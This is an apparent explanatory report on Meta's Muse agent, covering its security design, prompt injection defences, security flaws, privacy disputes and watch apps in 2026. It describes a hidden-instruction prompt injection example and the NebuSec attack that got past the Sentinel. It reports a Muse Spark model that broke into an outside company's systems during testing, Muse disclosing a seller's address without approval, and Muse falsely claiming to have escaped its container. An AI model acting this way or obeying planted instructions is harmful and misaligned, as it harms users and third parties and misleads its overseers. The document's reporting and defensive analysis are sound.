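The search uses no personal data beyond what the user typed, so the Sentinel can probably allow it without asking. If the user had left out the size, Muse might have looked for the watch's receipt in their email. The tool that read the receipt would then be tainted, and its next request to a website would need a permission or an approval.

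Muse finds a strap for $24 at a shop that the user has never bought from, puts it in the basket and goes to the checkout. The Sentinel stops the purchase there and sends an approval request with the details to the app. If the user refuses, Muse can't pay.

If the user approves, Stripe's Link issues a card number for this one purchase. According to UncoverAlpha, the number works only at that shop, for that amount and for a limited time. The shop charges it like any other card, and Link collects the money from the user's real card. Neither Muse nor the shop receives the real card's number. Anyone who later stole the shop's customer records would get a card number that no longer works.

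If a shop already has the user's card on file, Muse can pay with that card instead of a one-time number. The user still has to approve the exact purchase.

Muse can still choose a bad strap. The user can decline the purchase when Muse asks for approval, or use Link's purchase protections afterwards. Meta listed free cover for lost or damaged items, refunds if the price drops, and free returns on eligible purchases.

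### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in something the agent reads. For example, a user asks Muse to add the ingredients from a neighbour's emailed lasagne recipe to a shopping list. The email ends with an instruction for AI assistants to add forty lemons, written in white on a white background. The user can't see the instruction, but Muse reads the email as plain text, without colours. If the attack works, Muse adds the lemons to the list.

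The trick can work because the language model receives the user's request and the neighbour's email as one piece of text. Training teaches the model to follow the request and treat the email as information, but it doesn't always distinguish the two.

A real attacker would be more likely to ask for the user's private documents than for lemons. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned about agents that combine private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the agent collect the private data and send it to them. Muse has all three by design, as eesel pointed out, and it would be of little use without them. It couldn't book a dentist's appointment, for example, if it couldn't read the user's email, open web pages or send anything.

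Samsen Knowledge's *Agents Rule of Two*, a summary on a personal notes site, describes a similar warning from Meta's AI researchers. Their rule is that an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it handles untrustworthy material, it has access to sensitive data or systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. If it needs all three, a person must approve what it does. Muse as a whole needs all three, but many of its tools don't. A clean tool may read a stranger's web page and send requests, but it hasn't accessed the user's data. Muse seems to apply the rule to each tool separately by marking some as tainted, so that users don't have to approve everything.

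Muse has several defences against prompt injection. Meta trained the model to recognise and resist it, the harness labels outside material as untrusted, and classifiers check for planted instructions before the model acts on them. If an instruction gets past these defences, the agent has no real passwords to reveal, and the Sentinel still controls what leaves the VM. For example, an instruction to send the user's tax return to a stranger would have to get past the early checks, and would then succeed only if it matched a permission the user had already given or the user approved it.

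The early checks are less dependable than the later ones. In its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, Meta acknowledged that the original Muse Spark, like many competing models, was susceptible to prompt injection when working as an agent. By September, according to UncoverAlpha, Meta rated version 1.3 close to the best available models on its internal tests.

Tests of other companies' models suggest that training can do a lot to prevent prompt injection. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios on coding agents in a test commissioned by Anthropic. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. Willison called these "big claims" and would love to believe that Anthropic had solved the problem for users of its coding agent. The result is weak evidence about Muse, which uses a different model and works in inboxes and online shops. A fixed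 set of scenarios also doesn't measure how well a model resists real attackers, who can keep changing their approach until something works.

The Sentinel wouldn't stop planted text from adding forty lemons to the shopping list, because the list is on the VM and changing it sends nothing out. If Muse then ordered the groceries, the user would get an approval request but might not notice the lemons. Planted text could also bias a summary or push one hotel up a list of recommendations, and the answer would look normal to the user. An attacker who misleads the agent may also be able to use any lasting permissions the user has already granted.

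The barriers can also have flaws. In November, *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a chain of flaws that an attacker could exploit with one malicious web page.

### Mistakes and the bug bounty

Muse can also make mistakes when nobody is attacking it. It might book a table for the wrong Friday or reply to the wrong Sarah. The container and the hidden passwords don't prevent these mistakes, because the agent has permission to take those actions. An approval request helps if the user reads it carefully.

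Sheasha wrote that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", but that Meta expected the safety systems to make them much rarer and less damaging. Meta made this prediction about its own product on the day it launched. The statement is at least more candid than the phrase "no learning curve" in Meta's launch announcement, which could lead new users to think there is nothing to watch out for.

Meta also runs a programme that pays people for finding security flaws in Muse. It was limited to invited researchers before the launch, and Meta opened it to everyone on 8 September. A valid report can earn up to $300,000, or up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user. The size of the single-user reward suggests that Meta considers such attacks both serious and possible.

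### The planned Confidential VM

The Muse Secure VM keeps other users out. Singleton told WIRED that Meta could technically access users' Muse data, but that company policy forbids it. Users have to trust that Meta will follow this policy and that no employee, hacker or court will get access despite it.

At launch, Meta announced a second version, the Muse Confidential VM, to remove the need for that trust. It would encrypt the whole machine, including the user's conversations with Muse, and only the user would have the key. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal, is working on it with Meta.

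Ordinary encryption protects files in storage, but a computer has to decrypt them to work on them, and whoever runs the computer can then read them from its memory. The Confidential VM would avoid this with a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the processor closes off even from the machine's owner. All Systems Go!'s *Disk encryption using attestation for Confidential VMs* (2026), a conference abstract about the general technique, notes that Intel and AMD both make processors that can do this. In the setup it proposes, the VM receives the key to its disk only after proving its identity.

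In Meta's design, the keys would be on the user's devices. Since a company could promise all this and then run different software, Meta also plans to let selected security firms examine the source code regularly. It would publish the finished programs and a public log, so users could check that they were connecting to the software the firms had examined.

Meta has used this kind of hardware before. Its *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system that lets AI summarise unread messages or suggest wording without Meta being able to read the messages. Muse is a harder case because it stores years of personal data and works for hours while the user is away. Its language model also runs outside the VM, so Meta would have to protect the data there as well to keep its promise.

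The Confidential VM would do little against prompt injection. It keeps Meta out, but if the user asks Muse to read an email containing a planted instruction, the agent reads that instruction inside the encrypted VM.

Meta promised the Confidential VM for "later this year", and Axios reported that the company aimed to release it before the end of 2026. No launch seems to have been reported by early December. Unless Meta released it quietly or to a small group, people who started using Muse from a watch in November were still relying on the Secure VM and Meta's policy.

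## Security flaws and privacy disputes, August to November 2026

Muse had several security and privacy problems in its first three months. Outside researchers found flaws in the Mac app, the virtual machines and the feature for sharing conversations, and Meta's own engineers had found others before the launch. Most of these flaws don't seem to have harmed anyone. The clearest exposure of real users' information came in October, when researchers found thousands of links to shared conversations.

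### The Muse Spark incident in August

The first incident involved the language model, not the agent. In early August, a month before the launch, Meta disclosed that a model had broken into another company's systems during a test. The OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and the tester as Irregular, a firm that evaluates AI models. Irregular had set up the cybersecurity test incorrectly, giving the model internet access. The model then exploited a vulnerability in the other company's systems and made changes there.

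Meta said the model had acted much as other models had in cases already reported, according to Cyber Daily's *O for a muse of fire* (2026). Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had also broken into outside systems. The incident shows why Meta would want to restrict an agent's network access, since a Muse Spark model could already find and exploit a security hole when it had a connection. It doesn't reveal a flaw in Muse, which wasn't available yet.

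### VM escapes before the launch

Meta employees complained about Muse during internal testing, and Sheasha acknowledged on launch day that the tests hadn't always gone well. On 5 October, Koebler reported a more serious complaint in 404 Media, this one about the security work. The report drew on internal posts, security documents and an anonymous source at Meta.

In August, Meta saw "a sudden spike in reported KVM escapes", according to one of those posts. KVM is the Linux software that runs Muse's virtual machines (VMs). In an escape, a program gets out of its VM and reaches the physical computer running it or other users' VMs. According to Koebler's source and the documents, at least one of the flaws could have let an ordinary Muse user read sensitive internal Meta databases.

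This danger differs from that of a malicious email because Meta gives every Muse user a computer inside its own data centres, and an attacker would only have to sign up to get one. In their post, the executives called hosting agents for the public "a fundamentally different paradigm" for the company.

Several of the flaws were in the Linux virtualization software, and at least one was related to a flaw that became public in July. Meta began a hardening effort on 27 August, 12 days before the launch. The problem reached Mark Zuckerberg, and several security teams worked nights and weekends. They reduced the number of internal systems that agents could reach and limited the network addresses the machines could contact.

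Koebler's source described "half-baked protections being rushed out to enable the launch" and said many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable. Meta told 404 Media that it was proud of its work to make Muse "safe, secure and private".

The internal post supports the source's account of a rushed effort, but the prediction of a breach comes from one anonymous person. Koebler also noted that such a push isn't necessarily unusual before a big launch. The engineers found these flaws before Muse was public, and no attack using them seems to have been reported. However, according to the post, the hardening took a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of it may have continued after the first users arrived.

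### The Mac app

Meta released a Mac version of Muse on 17 September. With the user's permission, it can read files, notes, calendar entries and Apple's Messages, which Siegler had found missing from the iPhone connectors. On 21 September the security researcher Patrick Wardle, a former NASA and NSA employee, disclosed a flaw in the app. Malicious software already running on the Mac could take over the user's Muse session without special operating system permissions, according to Columbus (2026), in *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*.

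Wardle's demonstration used a compromised session on a Mac to get the location of a linked iPhone in Barcelona and make the phone scan for nearby Bluetooth devices. A person's Muse apps all control the same agent, so an attacker who takes over one may be able to reach the rest. This risk became more relevant when Meta added support for watches.

Meta fixed the Mac app within a day, and Wardle confirmed that the fix worked, but they still disagreed about how serious the flaw had been. David Singleton of Meta said it was not a remote exploit, because an attacker first needed to get software running on the user's Mac. Wardle replied that a remote attacker could trick the user into running it. Singleton's description was accurate, but people do fall for such tricks. Malware on a Mac can already do a lot of damage to local files, and through Muse it could also have reached the user's connected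 accounts.

Columbus noted that the flaw did not defeat the protections in Meta's cloud, and no real attack using it seems to be publicly known.

Columbus was also concerned that employees can connect a work email account or another business service to Muse without telling anyone. The employee gets a record of what the agent has done, but VentureBeat, which published the article, found no equivalent for the employer's security team. Some monitoring tools look only for accounts that employees have linked by signing in, so they would miss a service connected by giving Muse an API key, a kind of password for programs.

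VentureBeat connected Muse to a Google spreadsheet, and the agent added a row of data in nine seconds. The account was personal and had no company systems attached, so the test doesn't show whether an employer's controls would have stopped Muse. Meta did not respond to VentureBeat before publication.

### A flaw reported through the bug bounty

On 25 September, The Information reported that an outside researcher had found a flaw that could let an attacker access a user's virtual machine and the sensitive personal information on it. The researcher had reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026) carried Reuters' account of the story, and The News International's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warnings following security vulnerability disclosure* (2026) cited internal incident reports.

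Meta responded by adding a clearer safety warning inside Muse. A warning is useful if an attack depends on something the user does, such as sending the agent to an untrustworthy website. It is a weaker defence than the barriers described in the previous section, because those should work even when the user isn't paying attention. There seem to be no known victims of this flaw.

### Exporting the file system

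Another dispute began when Peter James asked Muse to archive all the files it could see and send them to Google Drive, and Muse did. *I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem* (James, 2026), published on 22 September, describes a download of about 2.7 gigabytes that unpacked to 6.8 gigabytes. It appeared to contain the whole file system of the Linux environment Muse was using for that session.

Much of the archive was ordinary Ubuntu software. It also held Muse's memory files and activity logs, Meta's internal documentation, the code that connects Muse to other services, and SSH key files, which programs use to log in to other computers.

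Whether this was a security failure depends on whose information was exported. Meta lets users view and download the files on their VMs, and James sent the archive to a Google Drive account James had connected. The export doesn't show that Muse gave away another user's data or that the Sentinel let through something the user hadn't wanted. Meta's internal documentation is more concerning because attackers could study it for weaknesses. The SSH keys would be a serious problem if they opened other Meta computers, but harmless if they worked only within that environment.

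In the same chat, Muse wrote that it had escaped its container. James called this unverified. A language model can easily generate false text about its own actions, so the message is poor evidence of an escape.

### The NebuSec demonstration in November

On 20 November, the security firm NebuSec published the most serious technical finding about Muse after the launch, an attack that got past the Sentinel. If the agent opened a malicious web page, the attacker could alter the user's conversations and stored memories and copy them to an outside server. The user would not see an approval request, according to The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026).

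The researchers then used further flaws to take full control of the VM. This gave them access to the saved files, and to the password store and the Sentinel, both of which Meta had kept outside the agent's container.

NebuSec said the attack succeeded even though each of Muse's controls worked as designed. This is more worrying than a single broken control because it suggests gaps between the controls. However, the researchers did not break out of one user's VM into the server underneath or anyone else's machine, which was the danger Meta's engineers had worked on in August.

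NebuSec carried out the attack in a laboratory and said Muse's team had fixed all the flaws before the firm published them. Meta had not publicly confirmed the fixes or commented when The Hacker News reported the story on 21 November. NebuSec did not say whether anyone had accessed users' data before the fixes. Muse had been on watches for 11 days when NebuSec published, and without dates for the fixes, it is unclear whether the first watch users were exposed.

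### Shared conversations

Muse users could share conversations and other pages by link. On 20 October, Ars Technica reported that researchers at the security firm Claroc had found more than 6,800 of these links. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* (Wilkins, 2026) lists some of what the researchers could read: company revenue documents, loan applications, bank transactions, income details and a workplace holiday calendar.

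Each link's address combined the conversation's title with a string of random characters, which made it hard to guess but protected the page only while the address stayed secret. When people opened the links, the addresses could end up in searchable public records of internet lookups. Collecting the links "took one query," though the researchers had expected it to be difficult.

Meta told Ars Technica that it had switched off the sharing feature. TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* calls this a suspension, so Meta may bring sharing back in another form.

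The researchers found these pages without breaking into a VM or tricking the agent. Users had chosen to share the pages, so this differs from a leak of private conversations. But someone who sends a loan application to a partner or an accountant doesn't expect strangers to find it through a search. Nobody besides the researchers seems to have been caught using the links, though others could have found them the same way.

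In another case, Muse itself gave a seller's home address to a buyer without the seller's approval, the Guardian reported, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Carolina Man Sues Meta After Facebook Pages Were Disabled* (2026). A user would expect Muse to ask for approval before doing this. The seller may have let Muse answer messages from buyers, and that permission may also have covered a message containing an address. A buyer who collects something in person eventually needs the address, but the seller may want to decide who gets it and when.

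### Information about other people

Muse's memory also holds information about people who have never used it. For example, an agent that remembers a friend's dietary restrictions for a dinner party has to store information about that friend. In early October, journalists reported that Muse was keeping detailed files on non-users. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta's Muse Is Spying on All Your Friends and Family*, warned of a privacy risk to people loosely connected to a user.

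Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, wrote that Meta's 3.9 billion users could feed Muse's memory of friends, family and contacts. That figure counts people who use Meta's services, not people Muse has files on. Muse itself had only a tiny fraction as many users. But each person who connects an email account gives Muse access to messages from everybody who has written to them.

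Only the user can open and delete these memories, and the friend may not know they exist. People have always kept address books and old letters without asking permission, but an agent can gather details from years of email in one place. The memory benefits the user, but the friend takes on some of the risk and gets little in return.

In *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American privacy group, objected to the amount of data that Muse gathers.

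### Meta's promises about user data

Zuckerberg wrote on X that Muse was "built from the ground up for privacy and security", and users of the site attached a correction to the post. Meta had also made three specific promises, about advertising, training and staff access.

Meta promised not to share conversations with Muse, or the data on users' VMs, with its advertising systems. The promise matters because Meta makes most of its money from advertising, and a mailbox can reveal far more about a person than the posts they like. It does not obviously cover the records that Muse's activity creates elsewhere. Many online shops report their sales to Meta to measure and target their advertisements. If Muse buys running shoes from one of these shops, the shop might send a record of the purchase to Meta's advertising systems. The same would happen if the user bought the shoes without Muse, but an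 agent that does more of someone's shopping could create more of these records.

Users can also opt out of letting Meta train its models on their data. This protects only people who know about the setting and use it, and many people never change defaults. Information is hard to remove from a model after training, so opting out late may not undo earlier use. Friends whose messages appear in a user's conversation with Muse don't get to choose whether Meta trains on those messages.

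The third promise limits when Meta's staff can access a user's data. As Singleton acknowledged, Meta could technically read a Secure VM, so this promise depends on company policy. Such a policy can work well if the company records every access and punishes misuse, but users can't check whether Meta does so, and Meta could change the policy. Meta's answer to this criticism is the planned Confidential VM.

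That would resolve the issue of staff access, but not most of the autumn's problems. For example, encryption that blocks Meta's access would not have stopped Muse from disclosing the seller's address or kept the shared links out of public records.

### The Montana investigation and a lawsuit

On 23 November, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced a multistate investigation into Muse and sent Meta a civil investigative demand, a formal request for documents. Investigators can use these to seek evidence that users and journalists can't get, and states often send them before deciding whether to sue. Knudsen wants every document on how Meta uses data from Muse users, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026).

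The demand also covers the profiles that Muse may create "for every person in the user's life", use of Muse by minors, and how well Meta checks ages. Muse is supposed to be for adults only. The investigators will consider whether any failure by Meta to secure Muse violated the state's consumer protection laws. Knudsen's announcement did not name the other states.

Knudsen cited reports that Muse may have shown people other users' personal details, including bank balances, and called them "troubling allegations". If Muse did this by itself, it would be worse than anything the security researchers found, because the separation between users would have failed without an attack. The source of the allegation is unclear. The links that Claroc found included bank transactions, but users had created those links themselves, and the allegation may refer to something else.

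96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy* mentions another concern, that Muse reads emails and texts without permission. Meta says users choose which accounts to connect and how much access to give. But a user may give permission once without realising how much Muse will read afterwards.

Meta had 30 days to respond to the demand, and the deadline of about 23 December had not passed as of early December. An investigation does not establish that Meta broke the law.

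A lawsuit in South Carolina concerns reliability more than privacy. Joe Thomas, who runs an epoxy countertop business, used Muse to create and post videos on the company's Facebook pages. In early November, after Thomas gave the agent access to the pages, Meta's content moderation disabled them. According to Bot Mutiny, which cited 404 Media, the agent was suspected of being a hacker.

Thomas does all of the company's marketing through Facebook advertisements and said enquiries from new customers stopped. Thomas sued on 16 November, claiming at least $25,000 in lost work and seeking $75,000 in damages. Thomas said the agent, nicknamed "Baby Mia", drove the legal response. If this account is right, Meta treated as an intruder an agent that another part of the company had persuaded Thomas to use for running a Facebook page.

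## Voice calls and the watch apps, November 2026

Meta previewed spoken conversations with Muse at Connect, its annual conference, which it had scheduled for 23 and 24 September 2026 in Menlo Park, California (*Save the Date*). Users in the United States got the feature on 5 November and could call Muse from an Apple Watch starting on 9 November.

### Calling Muse

Meta's *Give Your Muse a Voice* (2026) introduced voice together with what the company calls expressive avatars. According to Gangwar's *Meta’s Muse AI agent gets a voice chat mode* (2026), the user starts a call by tapping a phone icon in the top-right corner of the conversation. The call takes place inside the Muse app, so the user doesn't dial a number and can also call on the web or on a Mac.

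Muse answers straight away, and the user can interrupt it mid-reply. The software therefore has to keep listening while it talks, and tell the user's voice from its own voice coming out of the speaker. Interrupting is useful for long answers. If Muse starts reading out hotels in the wrong city, for example, the user can correct it after the first one.

Developers commonly build voice modes in one of two ways. In the first, one program turns the user's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and another program reads the reply aloud. In the second, a single model takes in and produces sound, which can make replies faster and lets the model respond to tone of voice. It is unclear which method Meta's technology, Muse Realtime Voice, uses. The Muse Wonder models that Meta introduced in October accept sound but answer only in text, so if Muse runs on one of them, another program must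 produce the speech.

*Meta’s Muse Gets Real-Time Voice and Expressive Avatars, Not in Canada Yet* (Blake, 2026) lists some of the uses Meta suggested for voice calls, including brainstorming, planning a trip and rehearsing a job interview. Muse can also work in the background during the call. A voice chatbot could handle the interview practice, but planning a trip makes better use of an agent, which could look up flights while the user is still deciding on dates. A user's virtual machine can run several helper agents at once, which is probably how Muse talks and works at the same time.

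It is less clear what happens when the background work needs the user's permission. Muse's approval requests appear separately from the conversation, and the user's answer bypasses the language model. A spoken "yes" would reach Muse as part of the conversation, so it presumably wouldn't count. Someone talking to Muse while making dinner might then have to wash their hands and tap the screen before Muse could send an email.

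During a call, the avatar's lips move in time with Muse's speech, and its expression changes as it listens. Users can keep the avatar beside the chat, let it fill the screen, or choose voice only. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that people could now "phone call and video chat" with Muse, and mentioned asking it for advice about a "sticky situation". The video seems to be of the avatar. Neither Gangwar nor Blake mentions Muse using a camera to see the user.

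Users can switch between several hundred voices at any time. Meta's examples include an energetic New Yorker and a pirate.

At first, Meta released voice calls only in the United States. Canada's App Store still didn't list Muse on 5 November, and Blake reported that Meta had given no date for its release there.

### Dictation and calls on a small device

Watch owners could already avoid the tiny keyboard by dictating, so a voice call has to offer something more. With dictation, the wearer speaks, the software turns the words into a text message, and the reply arrives as text. This works well for a complete instruction such as "Add milk to my shopping list."

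Dictation works less well when Muse needs to ask something. If the user says, "Book dinner for Friday," Muse may need to know the time, the number of people and the kind of food. The user has to read each question on the screen, tap the microphone and speak again. On a call, the user can answer all three in a few seconds without looking at the watch.

Calls have drawbacks too. Listening is slower than reading, and a spoken list can't be skimmed. The wall of text that MBI Deep Dives got when searching for places to stay would be even more tiresome read aloud. Unless the wearer uses headphones, other people can hear both sides of the conversation, so calls are poorly suited to discussing private matters, such as a bank statement, in public. Text is still useful there, even with a keyboard a few centimetres wide.

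The avatar may help during long pauses, because when Muse goes quiet on a voice-only call, the user can't easily tell whether it is searching or the connection has dropped. Meta says the avatar's gestures show that Muse is following the conversation. It is unclear whether the avatar moves the same way on a watch as on a phone.

### Muse Charm and Meta's glasses

On 5 November, Meta said voice conversations were coming soon to Muse Charm and to its AI glasses. Gangwar and Blake both reported these plans without mentioning watches, which got voice first.

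Meta calls Muse Charm the first device made for the agent. Gizchina's *Meta Muse Charm Is Here* (2026) says it looks like a digital keychain and lists a touchscreen, two cameras and a fingerprint sensor. The device works without a phone. According to GadgetBond's *Meta launches Muse Charm, a $299 pocket AI companion* (2026), it has a 2-inch OLED screen, 5G and a battery that lasts up to 24 hours.

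The owner presses a button on the side of the Charm and speaks. Voice is the main way to control the device, and the screen shows the Muse character, according to a MacRumors report quoted in *Muse Charm* (Tsai, 2026). Meta suggests using the Charm to take notes, set reminders and give Muse tasks.

The Charm can go on a wrist strap, but it isn't a watch. In GadgetBond's main picture, it hangs from someone's trousers on a carry strap.

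Meta opened orders for the Muse Charm on 1 December at $299 and set the launch for 3 December. The price includes a year of Verizon 5G service, according to Levytam (2026) in *Meta's $299 Muse Charm AI Device Goes on Sale in the U.S.* Meta sells the Charm in the United States through the Muse app, and Bell (2026), in *Meta's Muse Charm is on sale now for $299*, explains that customers have to ask their agent to buy one. Only people who already use Muse can therefore order it, and each order also demonstrates the agent's ability to shop, though in a shop that Meta controls.

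Humane discontinued its Ai Pin, an earlier wearable AI device, in February 2025. Unlike Humane's customers, Charm buyers have already used the agent on another device, which gives Meta an advantage. But people who own a watch that runs Muse have less reason to buy extra hardware. The Charm's clearest advantages over an Apple Watch are its cameras and included mobile service, which many watch owners would have to pay for separately.

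When Meta launched Muse in September, it said the agent was "coming soon to AI glasses". When it released voice two months later, it still said only that voice would come to glasses "soon", and it had given no date for Muse on them. Meta's glasses already have an assistant that runs on Muse Spark models, but it is Meta AI, the company's chatbot, not the Muse agent. It is unclear whether any glasses had received Muse by early December.

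### The release on 9 November

The Apple Watch app arrived on 9 November in an update to Muse's iPhone app. MacRumors reported it that day, as did AppleInsider's *Muse AI now available on Apple Watch, but don't bother with it* (2026). According to EconoTimes, Meta announced the Wear OS app the same day.

The Muse account on X promoted both apps with a picture of the mascot wearing several smartwatches and captioned it with the claim that Muse could "work around the clock" from the wrist. Mehta wrote on 11 November that the post appeared that day, but it probably appeared two days earlier. X encodes the posting time in each post's ID, and the ID in Mehta's link corresponds to about 22:25 UTC on 9 November, half an hour after MacRumors published its article. The same calculation gives the correct date for Wang's post about voice.

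The earlier date also fits the other coverage. On 10 November, the Brazilian article *Meta leva agente de IA Muse ao Apple Watch* (TecStudio, 2026) described Muse on both Apple Watch and Wear OS. Meta therefore seems to have announced the two apps together, though it may not have offered the Wear OS version to everyone at once.

On the watch, the Muse character takes up most of the screen. The user can type or dictate a message to it, or call it. Mehta identified these options from the picture on X, and MacRumors listed the same three for Apple Watch.

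Apple Watch owners also get a Muse complication, so they can open Muse from the watch face instead of looking for it among their other apps. Mehta couldn't confirm one for Wear OS, though Google's system would allow Meta to add it.

According to EconoTimes, the watch apps give access to Muse's existing tools for working across a user's linked accounts. These tools handle email, arrange meetings, deal with bills, book reservations and order groceries. There is no sign that the watch apps add new tasks. Connecting an account for the first time probably still requires a phone or computer, because the user has to log in and choose how much access to give.

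### Which watches can run it

It is unclear which watches and software versions Muse supports. Neither Mehta nor EconoTimes gives a minimum version of watchOS or Wear OS, so anyone buying a watch to use Muse should check the app's store listing first.

Meta's other recent watch apps give a rough idea of what Muse may require. WhatsApp needs an Apple Watch Series 4 or later running watchOS 10 or later, according to *Meta releases WhatsApp app for Apple Watch* (Combs, 2025). T3 reported that Meta designed the Wear OS version for Wear OS 3. These requirements are much looser than those for Siri AI.

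Muse could also run on modest hardware. The watch has to display a cartoon character and send and receive messages and sound, but it doesn't have to run a language model. Calls need a microphone and either a speaker or headphones, and the oldest watches may be too slow for smooth animation. Meta could also support only recent software to avoid testing older versions.

Installing the Apple Watch version requires an iPhone, because the watch app comes with the iPhone app. Combs got WhatsApp working on the watch only after restarting both the phone and the watch. Restarting both may also help if Muse doesn't appear after an update.

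The watch apps also work only if Muse is available where the user lives, and no report of the watch release mentions a launch outside the United States. For now, Muse probably won't work on a new Apple Watch for someone in Toronto.

### Whether Muse runs on the phone or in the cloud

Mehta wrote that the Wear OS app still requires a phone to run the agent. This conflicts with Meta's account, in which the agent runs on the user's VM.

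The evidence for the cloud is much stronger. Sheasha, who described that design in September, helped build the system, and the users in XenoSpectrum's article found working computers when they inspected their VMs. Mehta doesn't cite Meta for the claim about the phone or describe a test.

Other Muse products also suggest that the agent doesn't run on the phone. People can use it without a phone, through a website or the Charm, and it keeps working after the user closes the phone app. If the agent ran on the phone, Meta would have had to build a second version of Muse to make this possible.

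Mehta may have been thinking of the tasks that the phone does handle. Some of Muse's connectors access data on an iPhone, such as health records, and Patrick Wardle's attack in September showed that Muse can have a linked phone carry out certain actions. A question about last night's sleep might therefore need the phone to be online, even if the agent answering it runs in a data centre.

It is unclear how a request gets from the watch to the cloud. The watch might connect directly to the VM, as the phone app does, or it might send the request over Bluetooth to the phone, which would forward it. Sheasha's article describes the system as it was two months before the watch apps came out, so it can't be used to determine which route they take. Both routes lead to the same agent, but only a direct connection would let someone use it without their phone nearby.

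Nobody seems to have confirmed that Muse works on a watch without its phone nearby. It would be technically possible, because Apple and Google both let developers write watch apps that connect to the internet without the phone. Meta's WhatsApp app for Wear OS already does this, so people who message Muse through WhatsApp may be able to leave the phone behind even if the Muse app needs it.

An owner can test in a minute whether the watch needs the phone. They can turn the phone off, connect the watch to Wi-Fi or its own mobile service, and ask Muse something that doesn't involve data on the phone, such as tomorrow's weather. If Muse answers, the watch can handle ordinary requests without the phone.

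If the phone's battery runs out, Muse should be able to carry on with any request that has already reached the VM, because the agent runs there rather than on the phone. However, it may have to stop at the first step that needs approval if the user has no other device to answer on.

### A dictated email, step by step

Suppose Ana, who has connected her Gmail account to Muse, is walking to a meeting. She opens Muse on her watch and says, "Email Dana that I'll be fifteen minutes late." For each step, the table lists what sources document and what is still unconfirmed for the watch.

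| Step | Documented | Unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Ana opens Muse | On Apple Watch, she can tap the complication (MacRumors) | Whether Wear OS has one |
| She dictates the request | Both watch apps accept dictation (EconoTimes) | Whether she can correct the text before sending it |
| The request reaches her VM | The phone and web apps connect to the VM directly (Sheasha) | Whether the watch does too, or goes through the phone |
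| Muse finds Dana's address and writes the email | Muse can use her mailbox if she has allowed it (Meta) | How much of the draft the watch shows |
| Muse asks for approval | Muse checks with the user before sending an email (Meta) | Whether Ana can approve it on the watch |
| The email goes out | With her permission, Muse can send email on her behalf (Meta) | Nothing specific to the watch |
| Ana learns the result | Muse keeps a record of everything it has done (Meta) | Whether the watch alerts her |

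Ana's earlier choices affect several of these steps. If she allowed Muse only to read her Gmail, it can find Dana's address and write a draft, but it can't send the email. She would have to change the permission first, possibly on her phone.

If the user has given Muse lasting permission to send certain emails, the Sentinel can let such an email through without asking. The user could then send it by speaking one sentence, with no taps afterward. This would be the most convenient way to use Muse from a watch, but it would also give the user the least chance to catch a mistake.

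Dictation can introduce mistakes. If the software transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", Dana will get the wrong message even if every later step works. It could also transcribe "Dana" as "Dana's", "Diana" or "Donna", and Ana may know a Donna who could receive the message instead. An approval request would give Ana a chance to notice these mistakes if it shows the recipient and the text.

The last step depends partly on ordinary notifications. If the Muse app on Ana's phone notifies her that her email was sent, the watch will probably show the alert too. Mehta expected users to be able to view updates on running tasks from the watch. These updates would be more useful for a long task, such as a flight search, than for an email that takes a few seconds.

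### Approvals and payments on the watch

Mehta's article is the main source on whether people can approve actions from the watch, but it is inconsistent. The summary says that the Wear OS app can approve tasks, while the body says only that users "should be able to" do so. The second wording suggests an expectation, and Mehta doesn't describe approving anything on a watch. MacRumors and EconoTimes list ways to contact Muse but don't mention approvals.

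Approval on the watch could work in at least three ways. Meta could show the full request in the watch app, with buttons to allow or refuse the action. The phone could pass a notification to the watch, and the user could open the request on the phone. Or the watch app could just tell the user that Muse is waiting. In the last two cases, Ana would still have to take out her phone to send her email, and it might have been quicker to dictate it there.

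As of 11 November, Meta had not said whether people could complete a payment on the watch or would have to confirm it on their phones, according to Mehta. It is unclear whether Meta has done so since.

Meta could reasonably let users approve emails on the watch but send purchases to the phone for approval. A wrong email saying that someone will be late is embarrassing, but a wrong purchase costs money, and the user has more to check, including the shop, item, price and delivery address. Until Meta explains how this works, anyone who uses a watch to ask Muse to buy something may want to keep their phone within reach.

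## Responses to the watch apps and the problem of approving actions on a small screen

The watch apps got a few days of news coverage after 9 November and little since. Most journalists repeated Meta's announcement and added a remark or two. AppleInsider told readers not to install the app. Nobody seems to have published a hands-on test by early December, so most of the evidence relevant to approving Muse's actions from a watch comes from research on other products.

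### The case for the apps

TechRadar's *Meta launches Muse AI agent for Apple Watch and Android Wear OS*, published on 12 November, playfully pointed to the "crucial seconds" it takes to pull out a phone or log in to a laptop, but the saving is real. *Quickdraw* (Ashbrook, Clawson, Lyons and colleagues, 2008) timed people reaching for a device on the wrist, in a pocket and on the hip, and found that the wrist was significantly faster. Getting the device out took up 78% of the time for the pocket and the hip.

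A few seconds matter for a request as short as "Add milk to my shopping list," but hardly matter for planning a holiday, which will take a while on any device.

The apps are also partly hands-free. The user normally has to tap once or twice to start a call to Muse, but can then talk while cooking or carrying bags. The Muse Charm offers a more direct route to the agent than a watch app does. Meta advertises it with the line "One press. Then ask for anything," and adds that there are no apps to open.

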